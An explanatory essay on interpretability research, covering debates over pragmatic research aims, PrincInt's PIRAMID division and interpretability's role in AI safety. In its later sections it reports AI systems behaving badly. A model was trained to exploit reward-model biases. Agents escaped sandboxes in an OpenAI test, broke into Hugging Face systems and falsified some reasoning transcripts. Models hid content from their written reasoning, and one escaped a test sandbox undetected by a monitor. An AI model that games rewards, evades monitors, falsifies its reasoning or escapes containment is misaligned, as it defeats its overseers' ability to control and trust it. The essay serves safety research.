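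Some researchers think this attitude will drive out deeper science. A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them, and what they would have achieved if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Others reply that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that open-ended curiosity also helped create the AI systems people now worry about.

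*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different concern, that whatever a field measures decides which work survives. Interpretability methods take extra effort but compete with methods that don't look inside a model. If researchers keep only the interpretability methods that outperform these alternatives, they may discard work that produced understanding without improving a score.

Google DeepMind can answer part of this. A proxy task can itself be about understanding, because any prediction that could fail qualifies. That standard is close to the last of the four tests, and it would have favoured the modular addition work. In the announcement, Google DeepMind also describes ambitious research as one bet among several and doesn't ask anyone to stop doing it. The horizon of about ten years is harder to defend to someone who wants a theory like Newton's, but it makes sense for people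 who expect very capable AI within that time.

### PIRAMID

Others have committed more strongly to ambitious interpretability. In July 2026, the research organisation Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) announced PIRAMID, a division that applies statistical physics to ambitious interpretability. Like the proponents of scale-aware interpretability, its researchers assume that some details of a network matter at one scale but not at another. They aim for enough transparency to support high-confidence statements about what a model computes, and don't expect to explain every weight.

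| Group | Leader | Work so far | Next aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning theory | Dmitry Vaintrob | Posts on mean-field theory and superposition; a preprint on what certain idealised networks can learn | A case study that carries a statistic from a toy model to a real one, within months |
| Interpretability tools | Andrew Mack | Methods for finding features and eliciting behaviours; a preprint on an architecture that is interpretable by design | Affordable tools that help with safety tasks, within a year |
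| Data and validation | Ari Brill | Two papers on artificial data; code to generate it and train models on it | A public benchmark, within a year |

Much of the first group's work is on mean-field theory, which simplifies a large system by replacing the many influences on each part with their average.

The third group's data comes from percolation, a standard model in physics. Each cell in a large square grid is open with the same probability, independently of the others. When few cells are open, they form small clusters. Above a critical probability of about 59 per cent, one cluster stretches across the grid. At the critical point, there are clusters of all sizes, and their numbers follow a power law. The group hopes this data will resemble natural data, which also seems to have hierarchies and power laws. Because the researchers generate the data, they know its structure and can check whether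 a tool recovers it or produces a plausible story instead.

This would give interpretability something it badly lacks, but knowing the structure of the data doesn't tell us what a network learned from it. A network trained on balanced brackets, for example, could learn either nesting or counting from the same examples. If a tool fails to find the planted structure, the tool may be faulty, or the network may have found another way to make its predictions. PIRAMID plans to test for this by comparing tools and theories with what the model actually learns.

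The UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving have funded the work. The results announced in July were theory, tools and datasets, and did not include a measured improvement in the safety of a large model. The division plans to test its tools on tasks such as finding hidden triggers in models and detecting models that deliberately underperform, so its ambitious researchers will also use proxy tasks.

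### Measured results for safety

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal deception, power-seeking and other faults before a model's release. Anthropic says it wants interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In an early exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

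In a related case, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had trained to get high scores by exploiting known biases in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. For instance, the model added unwanted poems and told people who asked about law schools to call the emergency services. The features for these biases were active whenever the model talked to a user, even when the topic was unrelated to the biases.

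| Intervention | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the direction for recognising tests | Misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | About 8% |
| Suppress the features for reward-model biases | Probability of adding an unrequested poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| The same | Answers about law schools that mention the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
| The same | Answers about law schools that urge the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

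In the first row, a higher number is better because it reflects behaviour that the tests had missed. In the other rows, the researchers already knew which biases to look for, and the two law-school figures come from samples of only 50 answers. Lindsey and colleagues say that a search with their methods would very likely miss an important problem, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

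Physics-style work has had its clearest practical successes outside safety. Scaling laws help developers divide computing power between model size and data, and μP lets them avoid tuning huge models directly. The safety benefits that Simon and colleagues describe, such as firmer foundations for interpretability and a clearer basis for regulation, have not yet been achieved. Mapping and changing particular parts of a model has been more useful for safety so far, and the result from Sonnet 4.5 needed hardly any theory.

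Reading a model's internals still plays little part in investigating serious AI incidents. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a personal blog post by James Henry (2026), notes that investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained passages the agents had successfully falsified. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own. METR could not query the main model involved, so lack of access as well as immature tools explains the omission.

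Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In May 2026, the institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

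A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

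A separate test measured whether models could escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

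These findings make interpretability more important but no more capable. Researchers were able to trace the Texas step, a piece of reasoning that a model carries out in its activations alone. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes presumably involves many such steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that must write out long reasoning, other things being equal, until interpretability can provide similar insight.

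### Will AI do this science first?

Simon and colleagues argue that people should still work on a theory of neural networks, even if AI systems will soon understand the networks better than people do. Theory is already useful, they say, so the work can be useful before that happens. They also think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and they expect human experts to remain involved. Finally, people who don't want AI systems to police themselves will need a theory that humans can understand.

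The prediction about human experts has held up least well. Six months after Simon and colleagues published it, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow reported. AI agents also do some interpretability work. They wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and Google DeepMind considers it progress that agents can now run some investigations.

But while a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, there is no comparable check for an explanation of a network. Several explanations may fit the same evidence, and an automated system could produce plausible ones faster than anyone could examine them. This matters most when the system producing the explanations is the one people distrust, or a closely related one. People can rely less on its explanations by asking for predictions that they can test themselves, such as what the model will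 answer when they replace Texas with California.
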